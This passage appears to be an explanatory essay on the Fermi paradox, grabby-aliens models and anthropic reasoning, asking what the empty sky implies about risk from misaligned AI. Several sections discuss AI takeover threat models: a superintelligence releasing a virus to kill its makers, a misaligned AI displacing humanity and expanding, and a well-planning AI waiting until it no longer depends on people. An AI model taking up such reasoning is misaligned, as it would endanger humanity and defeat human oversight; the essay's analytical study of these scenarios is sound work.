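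Hard steps make this problem worse. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) reports that if evolution needs hard steps, we would be much less likely to orbit a yellow star, unless life can't survive on tidally locked planets, which always keep the same side towards their star. Many planets in the habitable zones of red dwarfs are probably tidally locked. Hanson and colleagues reply that flares, tidal locking and lost atmospheres rule out life only if it has to follow a path like Earth's. Life on ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of these problems.

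Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, draw a weaker conclusion than Kipping from the same facts. Our orbiting the Sun counts against red dwarfs hosting a large majority of all life, but they could still host about as much as Sun-like stars do. It might also be evidence only that Sun-like stars produce more individuals, not more civilisations. Unless we assume that life follows a similar timetable around both kinds of star, we can't use the time we appeared to infer when red-dwarf life appears, so most of it could lie in the future.

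With that last possibility, the deadline could still work as an explanation. Kipping allowed every star the same three billion years before observers could appear. But small stars can take up to a billion years to settle down, and their early radiation is harsh. If life around them usually starts much later than life around stars like the Sun, a deadline could arrive before it begins, which would explain both when we appeared and why we orbit a star like the Sun. This requires an extra assumption about red dwarfs, though, and it is simpler to assume that they are barren.

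There is also less need for a deadline to explain why we are early if planets become uninhabitable before their stars die. Kipping cites geological estimates that a planet like Earth stays suitable for observers for 5 to 10 billion years. With a limit of 10 billion years and six hard steps, Hanson and colleagues find that we are still among the earliest 11 per cent or so. We would be that early by chance about one time in nine, so our earliness is weak evidence that expanders fill half the universe.

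### Were the steps really hard?

Carter inferred hard steps from the fact that humans took about half of the Sun's lifetime to appear. He could see no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that on the rare planets where it evolves in time, it tends to appear late.

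Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, offer another explanation for why we arrived late. The Earth's surface may have taken billions of years to become suitable for humans, and complex cells and animals may also have had to wait for suitable conditions. Once those conditions existed, each stage may have been fairly likely to evolve.

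Supporters of hard steps point out that the main candidates (the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) each seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues answer that an event can be unique for reasons other than improbability. They accept that the candidates are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average, as Carter's model predicts, and don't claim to have refuted the model. The debate continues in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), which considers the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks.

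If Mills and colleagues are right, waiting for the planet to change uses up time without adding hard steps, which weakens the argument from our early date but doesn't eliminate it. When Hanson and colleagues gave all stars equal weight and let planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we came out among the earliest 1 per cent for any number of steps. Red dwarfs therefore matter more to the argument than hard steps do.

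Easier evolution would also mean more civilisations, and so more chances for one to build an AI that expands. Kipping left hard steps out of his 2026 model because he thought the dispute over them had reduced the impact of Hanson's model. Without them, he still found that very few expanders would be enough to fill the universe. Rejecting hard steps removes some of the evidence that expanders exist, but it gives no reason to think they are rarer.

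### Why are we not among the expanders?

The philosopher Walter Barta (2023) argues in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* that the model brings back the puzzle it was meant to solve. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers. If expanders fill the universe, most observers should live in their territories. We don't, so we are early again, this time compared with the expanders' own populations.

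Hanson and colleagues can answer that they compare us only with civilisations that arise independently, which excludes descendants living in captured galaxies. Barta replies that if we may leave out the expanders' populations because we know we don't belong to them, we may leave out observers around red dwarfs for the same reason. The date at which we appeared would then need no explanation, so it would no longer be evidence for a deadline.

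Misaligned AI would weaken Barta's objection. He considers the possibility that expanders contain almost no observers, either because they are automated projects or because they behave intelligently without being conscious. He finds it odd that anything would spread so far and leave its territory nearly unpopulated. That would be odd for a biological species, but a paperclip maximiser has no reason to want a population. If AIs of this kind did most of the expanding, the universe could fill up while most observers still lived on planets like ours. Barta's objection to the deadline would then fail, but only if the AIs don't count as observers, and nobody knows whether they would be conscious.

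## What the empty sky says about the risk from AI

Some writers think that the Great Filter is late and that AI is the cause, which would make the empty sky a warning about our near future. Others reply that if a misaligned AI spread through space, it would have passed the filter, so we should be able to see it.

### The case for AI as the Great Filter

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, arrives at AI by ruling out other candidates for the filter. He takes the Copernican principle to mean that life should be common on planets like ours, so whatever stops civilisations probably lies ahead of us. Natural disasters seem too infrequent: he cites a 2019 estimate that they have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year. Climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond to, and humanity has already survived several decades with nuclear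 weapons. AI is harder to control, and we don't fully understand it. Bailey compares an advanced AI to a second intelligent species on the same planet, and notes that the Neanderthals died out after they met our species.

The first step of this argument is weak because it ignores an observer selection effect: we would find ourselves on a planet with life even if it were the only one in the universe. The extinction estimate doesn't help, because it concerns how long a species lasts, not how hard it is for life to begin. Bailey also warns that we underestimate disasters that would have left nobody to record them. That warning applies to nuclear war as much as to asteroids.

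The astronomer Michael Garrett gives a more definite mechanism in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argues that progress in AI depends mostly on computing and data, so superintelligence might arrive within decades, while settling another planet requires energy, new materials and protection from a harsh environment, and may take centuries. Until then, the whole species lives in one place, where a single catastrophe can kill everyone. Rival powers might let AI control their weapons and blunder into a nuclear war that destroys the machines too. Or a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release a virus to kill them.

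Garrett thinks a species spread over several planets would be safer, because if one planet were lost, the inhabitants of the others could learn from it. A commenter on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objected that a superintelligent AI would reach the colonies before the settlers did, since it can withstand much greater acceleration.

From this race between technologies, Garrett infers that civilisations typically communicate by radio for only 100 to 200 years. He puts that lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The astronomical terms multiply to about 0.1 a year, and he uses another 0.1 for the chance that a suitable planet produces a technical civilisation. The number of such civilisations in the Galaxy at any one time is then

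N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

which comes to one or two. With so few, we would expect radio searches to have found nothing.

This agreement with the observations is only weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived. Garrett calls his second 0.1 highly optimistic and says biologists prefer values many orders of magnitude lower. If the right value is one in a million, civilisations could last a million years each and N would still be only 0.1. The figure of 100 to 200 years is also a guess about our own future, which Garrett applies to all other civilisations.

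Garrett's optimistic numbers also create a problem for his explanation. They imply that a new technical civilisation appears in the Galaxy every century, or about 50 million in five billion years. For an even chance that none of them left behind an AI that filled the Galaxy, each must have had no more than about one chance in 72 million of doing so. Yet Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy after their makers had gone. He treats the absence of galaxy-wide civilisations as more evidence for a filter that acts within a few centuries. But an AI that outlived its makers would have survived that filter, and Centauri Dreams points out that our searches should have detected its activities too.

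### Why an AI takeover should be visible

Robin Hanson made the same objection in a blog post years before Garrett's paper. He was discussing disasters that might stop civilisations from making visible use of the resources around them, and added in brackets that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". He had already counted intelligent machines among the possible colonists in his original essay on the Great Filter.

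Gregory Lewis expanded the remark into the 2012 LessWrong post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, and later republished it on his website as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. He argued that if most of the filter lies ahead of us, human-stage civilisations are common. If misaligned AI usually destroyed them, we should see many of these AIs, or one should have reached us already. Lewis concluded that the more confident we are that the filter is ahead of us, the less we should think of AI as the main danger. Someone who is sure that AI is the main danger should conclude that most of the filter is behind us.

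Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he and his colleagues had always thought misaligned AI made the empty sky harder to explain. Another participant pointed out that a late filter other than AI would have to be some unidentified danger much more likely to stop us than AI is. Yudkowsky did not particularly expect such a danger. He mentioned that most species like ours might live in the territory of an older civilisation whose AI lets them develop but forbids them to colonise galaxies. He suspected, and hoped, that there is a "hidden rarity factor", an early step far less likely than it looks.

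One participant in that discussion asked who had ever claimed that AI was the filter. Another said they had found nobody, but a third pointed to the writer George Dvorsky. Bailey and Garrett have since argued for this idea at length.

Bailey suggests a version in which the AI leaves home, moves through the cosmos and kills any biological rivals that reveal themselves. This might explain why we hear from no biological civilisations, but it wouldn't explain why we don't see the AI. The AI would have to reach every new civilisation in time and yet leave the stars in its territory looking natural.

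AI could also be the filter if it destroyed civilisations before anything could leave their home planets. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* notes that self-replicating probes need AI, and that a filter that acts only after a civilisation has such probes cannot explain why we see none. Ivliev's explanation in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* is that no civilisation near enough to reach us got as far as AI-run industry in space, which also places the filter before that stage.

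That leaves a period in which AI can destroy a civilisation but can't yet survive without it. An AI able to design a virus might still depend on people to run its power stations and make its chips. But an AI that plans well would have a strong reason to wait until it no longer needed them. So this kind of filter fits automated weapons and carelessly used tools better than a misaligned AI that sets out to replace its makers.

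### Garrett's later explanation

Garrett has since proposed that advanced civilisations survive but become undetectable. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, calls this a "transcendence filter", as opposed to rarity or self-destruction. He describes a civilisation's technology by a single level, K, that grows exponentially at a rate α. We can detect it only while K lies between a minimum, below which its signals are too weak, and a maximum, above which it uses methods we don't know how to look for. The time it spends in that range is

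τ = (1/α) ln(K_max / K_min)

Garrett supposes that the top of the range is a million times the bottom, which is about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every five years, the civilisation is detectable for about 100 years. If machines are in charge and technology doubles every year, that falls to about 20 years.

He then replaces L with τ in the Drake equation, and a window of 100 to 200 years again gives one or two detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. The 2024 paper attributed a number that low to AI killing nearly everyone, whereas the 2025 paper attributes it to civilisations advancing so quickly. Failed radio searches support both explanations equally, so we can't use them to tell whether civilisations tend to survive AI.

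A civilisation can give up radio for a better way to communicate, but it can't use energy without giving off heat. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, accepts that waste heat from megastructures could remain detectable for far longer than τ, whatever technology produced it, and recommends looking for it. The short window may therefore explain why we hear nothing from civilisations that use little energy, but it doesn't explain why we see no paperclip maximiser that has taken over a galaxy's starlight.

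### Does the empty sky make misaligned AI unlikely?

Lewis also thought the empty sky was substantial evidence that AI makes up a smaller share of the risks we face than we would otherwise think. If thousands of civilisations had reached our stage and none had produced a visible AI, we would have good reason to think that civilisations seldom produce one. But if we are the first to reach this stage, no other civilisation has had the chance to. How much we should revise our view of AI therefore depends on how likely we already thought it was that no others had reached our stage.

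Suppose that civilisations at our stage either usually produce a visible expander, with a chance of 0.5 each, or almost never do, with a chance of 0.0001 each. At first we think these equally likely. Suppose also that there have been either no other civilisations whose expanders we could have seen by now, or 1,000. If there have been none, the sky is certain to be empty. If there have been 1,000, the chance of an empty sky is

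0.5¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁰¹ if they usually expand

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905 if they almost never do

Let *a* be the probability that we gave to there being no others before we looked. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(usually expand, given an empty sky) = a / [a + a + 0.905(1 − a)]

| Probability of no others, before looking | "Usually expand", before looking | "Usually expand", after seeing an empty sky | Probability of no others, after seeing an empty sky |
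|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% | 48% | 95% |

An empty sky should change someone's mind a great deal if they were confident that the universe was full of civilisations, but hardly at all if they already thought we were probably alone, because then they expected an empty sky either way.

The result also depends on the number of others. If the alternative to being alone is 100,000 civilisations, at least one of them would almost certainly have expanded, even if each had only a one in 10,000 chance of doing so. If we start with even odds of being alone, the 50 per cent then stays at 50 per cent, and we become almost certain that there are no others. We could conclude that expansion is unlikely only if we thought its chance might be far below one in 10,000, and found that at least as plausible as life or intelligence being extremely rare.

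The calculation assumes that all civilisations, including ours, have the same chance of expanding, and that we would see any expander. We would miss most very fast expanders, so the empty sky is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

### Misaligned AI and founders who keep control

The 50 per cent in the example covers every kind of visible expansion. Suppose we divide it equally between the view that founders usually expand and stay in charge and the view that their AI usually displaces them and expands. An empty sky is equally probable under both views. With even odds on being alone, observing one lowers the probability of each view from 25 per cent to 17, and raises the probability that civilisations almost never expand from 50 per cent to 66. The two kinds of expansion remain equally likely, so the empty sky is no evidence about whether the founders or their AI would be in charge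 of an expansion.

It does make both less likely than extinction or staying at home. Suppose half of the probability for "almost never expand" stands for extinction by other means, such as war. Misaligned AI's share of the total risk of catastrophe then falls from 50 to 34 per cent. Lewis was right about the direction of the change, but if we had put 90 per cent on being alone, AI's share would fall only to 48 per cent.

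Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, shows how much a late filter would limit our chance of expanding. The filter must reduce the odds by at least 20 factors of ten to leave all the stars we can see empty. If even a tenth of those factors lie ahead of us, our chance of ever starting a visible wave of colonisation is less than 1 per cent. That limit applies to an AI that displaces us and expands just as much as to our descendants, but it doesn't apply to an AI that kills us and stays on Earth.

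*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* allows that, with an early filter, the danger from AI could be high and the sky would still be empty. For example, a planet might have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life might then have only one chance in ten of building AI safely. Nine in ten civilisations would lose control of their AI, but the sky would be empty because almost no civilisations would arise.

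### How likely we are to be alone

The worked example requires a probability that there are no other civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make the most careful attempt to estimate it in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. They argue that the paradox comes largely from putting a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation, as if we knew its value.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an imaginary equation to show how a single guess for each unknown can make an empty galaxy seem far less likely than it is. In the equation, the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine numbers, and all we know is that each lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average, 0.1, for all nine, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw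 each number at random from its range, many times over, the galaxy comes out empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few very low numbers are enough to make the product tiny.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first combined other researchers' published estimates for each term. This gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then assessed for themselves what is known scientifically about each term. The origin of life is by far the least certain, because nobody knows how improbable the chemistry is. They give it a range of some 200 orders of magnitude, with the middle at a generous one origin of life per habitable planet.

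With these ranges, the average number of detectable civilisations in a galaxy like ours is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32, because a small share of very crowded cases pulls up the average. The chance that we are alone is 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. These figures cover only civilisations detectable at one time, so a galaxy counted as otherwise empty may have had others that died out. When Sandberg and colleagues used the most optimistic published values for everything except the origin of life, the chances of being alone were still 41 and 32 per cent.

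If we use 38 per cent as the chance of no others in the worked example, the 50 per cent for "usually expand" falls to about 29. That is a real change, but it is far from ruling out misaligned AI. Sandberg and colleagues also calculate that the empty sky should raise the chance that we are alone to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the Galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. Failure to find signals from nearby stars has the smallest effect, and the absence of any settlement in our part of the Galaxy has the largest. We can't use these higher figures to start the example, because that would count the empty sky twice.

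Sandberg and colleagues also work out which terms in the equation we should revise. The empty sky reduces the median estimate for the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, but it reduces the median lifetime of a civilisation by at most about half. We should revise our least certain estimates the most, and we know much less about how life begins than about how long civilisations last. They conclude that the empty sky is very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

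This conclusion depends on the ranges they chose. They let lifetimes vary over eight orders of magnitude, but the share of intelligent species that become detectable over only two. They say the conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the earlier steps were less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the share that become detectable were radically uncertain. Showing in a laboratory that life starts easily would remove much of the support for the conclusion, as would a good reason to think the chance of surviving AI might be one in a billion billion. Neither Bailey nor Garrett has given such a reason.

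### How much depends on the starting assumptions

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, ask what the empty sky implies about humanity's future. They write the expected number of visible supercivilisations as Npq, where N is the number of planets that could support life (perhaps 10²²), p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q is the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. Since we see none, Npq can't be large.

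The value of q is the same whoever runs the supercivilisation. A low q means that neither our descendants nor a misaligned AI is likely to settle the galaxies.

Verendel and Häggström split p into the chance that simple life arises and the chance that it leads to a civilisation, then try different starting assumptions about these two numbers and q. They first treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each, independently of the others. With N at 10²², an empty sky then lowers the expected value of q from 0.5 to about 0.04, which looks alarming. But this starting point implies a chance of only 10⁻⁵⁰ that life arises on fewer than one planet in 10⁵⁰. They consider that chance far too low, since life might need the random assembly of a long and very specific molecule.

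They next treat every order of magnitude between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1 as equally likely. The expected value of q then starts at about 0.0043, and the empty sky lowers it by only about 2 per cent. The drop is small because the three numbers were probably tiny, which made an empty sky almost certain from the start. So two people with different starting assumptions could reasonably draw very different conclusions about q from the same sky, and there is little independent evidence to settle whose assumptions are right.

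Bostrom's worry about finding life elsewhere is justified under both of these assumptions, because discovering simple life on another planet would lower the expected value of q further. But Verendel and Häggström also consider a universe that is either friendly to complexity at every stage or hostile to it at every stage. In the extreme case, all three numbers are equal. The expected value of q given the empty sky is then roughly 2 in 10 billion, and discovering life would raise it about a hundredfold, to roughly 2 in 100 million. They find this version too extreme to be a good choice, but it shows that finding alien life need not be bad news.

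Sandberg and colleagues tested two ways the terms might be linked: life spreading from planet to planet, and gamma-ray bursts sterilising many planets at once. Both had a modest effect on their results. Verendel and Häggström had a somewhat different link in mind, a universe in which the same underlying conditions make every step easy or every step hard.

Verendel and Häggström also leave out the observation that a civilisation arose on Earth. They follow Bostrom in treating it as no evidence about p, but under the self-indication assumption it would favour a high p.

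## What counting observers implies for human survival

Many authors, like Verendel and Häggström, think our existence is very little evidence about how common life is, as Brewer and colleagues note. Others think it is evidence for a universe full of civilisations like ours. If they are right, the absence of visible aliens is much worse news for human survival, because something must stop nearly all of those civilisations from expanding.

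### Two rules for counting observers

Suppose a fair coin decides how many people will exist. If it lands tails, there is one person, in room 1. If it lands heads, there are two people, in rooms 1 and 2. You wake up in a room, knowing all this but unable to see the number on the door. How likely is heads?

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), heads gets twice the weight of tails because it puts twice as many observers in our situation, so the chance of heads is two-thirds. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers that actually exist. Somebody would wake up in such a room either way, so the chance of heads stays at one half.

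Now we learn that we are in room 1. This was certain if the coin landed tails, but only 50% likely if it landed heads. The chance of heads therefore falls from two-thirds to one-half under SIA, and from one-half to one-third under SSA.

The fall to one-third follows the same reasoning as the doomsday argument, which replaces the room number with our place in the order of human births. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Under SSA, it would be surprising to be this early if trillions were still to come, so SSA favours a short future. SIA cancels this effect, because a longer history also contains more people we might have been. Another difficulty with SSA is that its answer depends on which reference class we choose, meaning the group of observers from which we imagine ourselves drawn.

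### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

SIA counters the doomsday argument, but Katja Grace found that it gives another reason to expect doom. In *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* (2010), she imagines three planets and three stages of life, with our stage in the middle. The Great Filter could lie in any of three places, and wherever it lies, one planet reaches the last stage.

| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach stage 1 | Planets that reach stage 2 (ours) | Planets that reach stage 3 | Total |
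|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

We start by treating the three cases as equally likely. SIA weights them by their populations, 3 to 5 to 7. We also know that we are at stage 2, so we keep only the numbers in that column, 1 to 1 to 3. Together, these steps raise the chance that the filter is ahead of us from one-third to three-fifths. With a realistic number of planets, the 3 would be replaced by an enormous number, and a late filter would be almost certain.

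The effect can overwhelm strong opinions. In a passage that Xu quotes in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Grace supposes that we saw only a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter is ahead of us, and were otherwise sure that at most one factor of ten is. If the whole filter is 22 factors of ten and 11 of them are ahead, civilisations at our stage are 10¹⁰ times as common as if only one were ahead. Multiplying that by one in a billion gives odds of ten to one in favour of half the filter being ahead.

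One critic objected that our existence on Earth can't favour any hypothesis about the filter, because every hypothesis already includes it. The critic withdrew the objection in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, using an example with four planets. Earth has a one-in-four chance of having life if an early filter lets life arise on only one of the planets, and is certain to have it if a late filter lets life arise on all four. *SIA won't doom you* makes a different objection, that Grace left out time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and any argument about the filter depends on how long civilisations have had to appear.

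In a companion piece about AI, *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010), Grace argues that SIA favours only disasters that stop a planet from producing a visible expander. An AI that colonises the stars doesn't do this, so SIA gives us no reason to think such an AI more likely. The same goes for a repressive world state that later settles other stars. It also goes for any disaster that would destroy the whole observable universe, because we would not be here if another civilisation had caused one.

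Hanson accepted both arguments and drastically raised his estimate of the risk of human extinction. But with expanding AI ruled out, he had trouble finding a disaster that could be the filter. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and sudden climate change all seemed unlikely to kill everyone, and he still thought almost all of the filter was most likely behind us.

The implications for AI are different under SSA. An AI that wipes out humanity reduces the number of future people whether or not it expands, so the doomsday argument makes such an AI more likely in either case, as long as the AI and its copies are outside the reference class. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of her thesis, explains that SSA favours a large filter only between stages that the reference class at least partly includes. The thesis itself, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010),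 concludes that we should raise our estimate of the chance of extinction if SIA, SSA or a third rule similar to SIA is correct.

### Dividing by q and by v³

Olson and Ord put the argument into a model of the whole universe. They call the chance that a human-stage civilisation goes on to expand between galaxies *q*, and the speed of expansion, as a fraction of lightspeed, *v*. Human-stage civilisations appear at a rate γ, so expanders appear at the rate γq. By Olson's earlier formula, the share of space that expanders have not yet taken is

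g = exp(−γqv³s)

where s measures the space and time in our past light cone. The derivation has four steps:

1. Choose any starting probabilities for q and v, written P(q) and P(v). Treat every order of magnitude of γ as equally likely, which makes its probability density proportional to 1/γ.
2. Apply SIA by multiplying by the number of civilisations in our situation, at our stage and date and in free space. That number is proportional to γ × g.
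3. The γ cancels the 1/γ, which leaves exp(−γqv³s) × P(q) × P(v).
4. Add this up over all values of γ. The integral of exp(−γqv³s) from zero to infinity is 1/(qv³s).

Since s is the same in every case, it drops out, and the result is

P(q) becomes P(q)/q

P(v) becomes P(v)/v³

with both rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Low values gain because they leave room for more civilisations like ours. If few civilisations expand, or they expand slowly, a great many can arise before the free space runs out. The model also answers the complaint about time, because it counts only civilisations that appear at our date.

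Suppose someone gives even odds to top speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light. Dividing by v³ multiplies the odds of the slower speed by (0.9/0.1)³, or 729, so its probability rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Olson and Ord regard this as a testable prediction. If SIA is right, Breakthrough Starshot, which aims at a fifth of lightspeed, should run into unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds come to look practical, either SIA or the model is wrong, and the gloomy conclusion about q loses its support too. Difficulties would be weaker evidence for SIA than such speeds would be against SIA or the model, since ambitious engineering projects often have difficulties.

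The effect on q is smaller but concerns us more directly. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 1 per cent should become 98 per cent confident in the lower figure. Their estimate of our chance of expanding then drops from about 25 per cent to about 2 per cent.

However, SIA doesn't make expanders rare. In step 3, γ and q appear only as a product, so halving q allows γ to double, and the expected number of expanders stays the same. SIA predicts so many civilisations at our stage that a fair number expand even though almost all fail. Kipping uses the tension between the crowded universe SIA favours and the silent one we see as indirect support for expanders, because something that prevents civilisations from arising would reconcile the two.

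All of this requires a wide range of values for γ. For speeds down to 0.1 and values of q down to one in 10,000, the range must extend well above 10,000 civilisations per billion years in a cube a billion light years on a side. Olson and Ord consider that a modest number, since our supercluster contains about 100,000 galaxies.

### Why an empty survey restores only the speed

Now suppose that astronomers carry out a survey that would detect a fraction *f* of the expanders whose light has reached us, and find none. The chance of that result is exp(−fγq(1 − v³)s). Multiplying it into step 3 and adding up over γ again gives a weight of

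1 / (q × [v³ + f(1 − v³)])

If f is zero, the bracket is v³ and nothing has changed. If f is one, the bracket equals 1 whatever the speed, and our estimate of v returns to where it was before we applied SIA. SIA favoured slow expansion only in combination with a large number of expanders, and slow expanders spend a long time in view before they arrive. A search that would have found them all, and found none, removes that advantage. For the even odds between 0.1 and 0.9, the formula gives:

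| Share of visible expanders the survey would detect | Probability of the slow case after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

Olson and Ord don't say what share existing surveys would have detected. It may be low, because most surveys have looked only at nearby galaxies.

The q stays outside the bracket because a survey measures the number of expanders, which depends on γq. Any value of q fits a given number if γ is adjusted to match. Even finding several expanders would leave our estimate of q where SIA put it, although the shape of their domains would let us work out v. Only the start of humanity's own expansion would undo the shift, and by then the information would be no use as a warning. The probability of that event is q, so observing it multiplies P(q)/q by q, which gives back P(q).

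### An expanding AI counts as a success

Olson and Ord also split q into a product of independent challenges that every civilisation has to pass, such as surviving until it can build probes and then choosing to launch them. SIA divides the starting probabilities for each factor by that factor, so we can't attribute all the bad news to a harmless cause, such as a lack of interest in space. They conclude that SIA raises our estimate of existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster) from every independent, universal source.

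That conclusion is too broad when applied to AI. Olson and Ord define q by whether a civilisation leads to cosmic expansion, whether or not its founders survive. A misaligned AI that kills its makers and expands across a thousand superclusters therefore counts as a success in their model. Olson and Ord don't draw this inference from their definitions themselves, but it agrees with Grace's argument.

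To see what difference it makes, take three views of what usually happens to civilisations at our stage, and suppose that we find them equally plausible:

- Founders expand 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise nothing expands.
- A misaligned AI displaces its makers and expands 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise nothing expands.
- Nothing expands 99 per cent of the time.

q is 0.9 under the two views on which expansion is usual and 0.01 under the view that almost nothing expands. After we divide by q, that last view has a probability of 98 per cent and the other two have about 1 per cent each. SIA makes both takeover by an expanding AI and human expansion much less likely than we thought, by the same factor.

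The probability has shifted to outcomes that leave nothing a distant observer could detect. These include war and engineered disease, but also an AI that kills everyone and then breaks down or never leaves its planet. SIA is therefore reassuring about paperclip maximisers but not about AI in general.

### The same model under different rules

In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, Cook (2022) tested how much these conclusions depend on SIA. He built a model with eight uncertain quantities, including the number of hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, the share of civilisations that expand and their speed. He explicitly counts an AI that destroys its makers and then spreads as an expander. He then updated on the date at which we exist, our planet's age and remaining habitable time, and the absence of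 visible expanders, using several rules for counting observers and three starting points that differ in how easily life arises.

| Rule | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe: life fairly easy | Middle | Life hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only observers outside expanders' territory | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

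Under SIA, we would almost certainly meet expanders eventually if we expanded ourselves. In the simulated world that best predicted our situation, only about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours expand, yet expanders already hold 22 per cent of the universe. SSA gives nearly the opposite answer from the same evidence, so the choice between SIA and SSA matters far more here than the starting view about life.

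The SSA figures also contradict Hanson and colleagues, whose argument from how early we appeared relies on SSA without naming it. In Cook's model, our earliness is more easily explained under SSA if planets around long-lived stars are barren, so there is no need to suppose that expanders set a deadline for civilisations to appear. Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues missed this because they switched reference classes. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing us with life on planets that last about as long as Earth, then judged us early by comparing us with all civilisations.

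If long-lived planets are habitable after all, expanders become more likely under SSA. Cook assumed that the longest-lived planets last at least 30 billion years, treated the other quantities as evenly uncertain, and found a 59 per cent chance that we are alone. The chance was 40 per cent if we know only that no expander has reached us, and might have failed to see one.

Cook's near-certainty under SIA also depends on his assumption that at least 1 per cent of civilisations expand. If expansion between galaxies might be impossible, or might succeed only one time in a trillion, SIA would weight that possibility heavily, because civilisations like ours could then be everywhere and none would ever crowd out the rest.

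### Simulations and other objections to SIA

The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two, which their evidence supports equally. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before the physicists can run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Most people find this reasoning absurd, but it follows from SIA, and Grace's argument has the same form.

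SIA also gives unlimited weight to any universe with infinitely many observers. Cook avoids this by counting observers only within a very large but finite region, and Olson and Ord count them per unit of volume. Brewer and colleagues propose a different rule. It includes a sampling step like the one in SSA, so it doesn't favour a universe merely for having a larger population.

Someone who accepts SIA in full may still have to reject the doomsday conclusion. Xu's essay, which draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, points out that Grace counts only observers on natural planets. An expander with the resources of many galaxies could run computer simulations of civilisations like ours. If the simulations contained a trillion times as many observers in our apparent situation as natural planets would under a late filter, SIA would favour expansion and simulation by a trillion to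 one. Xu concludes that under SIA we are probably in a simulation, and that SIA provides little information about the filter in the world outside it.

The algebra supports this. If every expander runs a fixed number of such simulations, Cook's formula makes the number of observers like us proportional to γ × q × g instead of γ × g. If we repeat Olson and Ord's derivation with this formula, the extra q cancels the 1/q and our estimate of q doesn't change, though the shift towards low speeds remains. A reply in the discussion of the forum version of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports the matching result from the full model, that SIA no longer implies doom once simulations are included.

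Xu assumes that a human civilisation runs the simulations. Cook suggests that expanders might also simulate other civilisations to learn about the values of those they could meet, and a misaligned AI could have the same reason. All of this is conjecture, and it depends on whether simulated people would be conscious. Xu replies that SIA magnifies even a small chance that they would be. Setting simulations aside and considering only civilisations on real planets restores the original shift in q.

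### Choosing instead of predicting

Xu and Cook both prefer to avoid choosing between SIA and SSA by using anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011. Under this theory, we decide what to do given that everyone in exactly our situation will do the same, without assigning a probability to being in one world or another.

In the coin example, suppose each person can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. If we care about everyone's total winnings, a ticket is worth up to 67 pence, because two people win if the coin landed heads and only one person loses the ticket price if it landed tails. If we care about average winnings, it is worth up to 50 pence. We therefore bet as if we accepted SIA in the first case and SSA in the second, although the coin has an even chance of heads in both.

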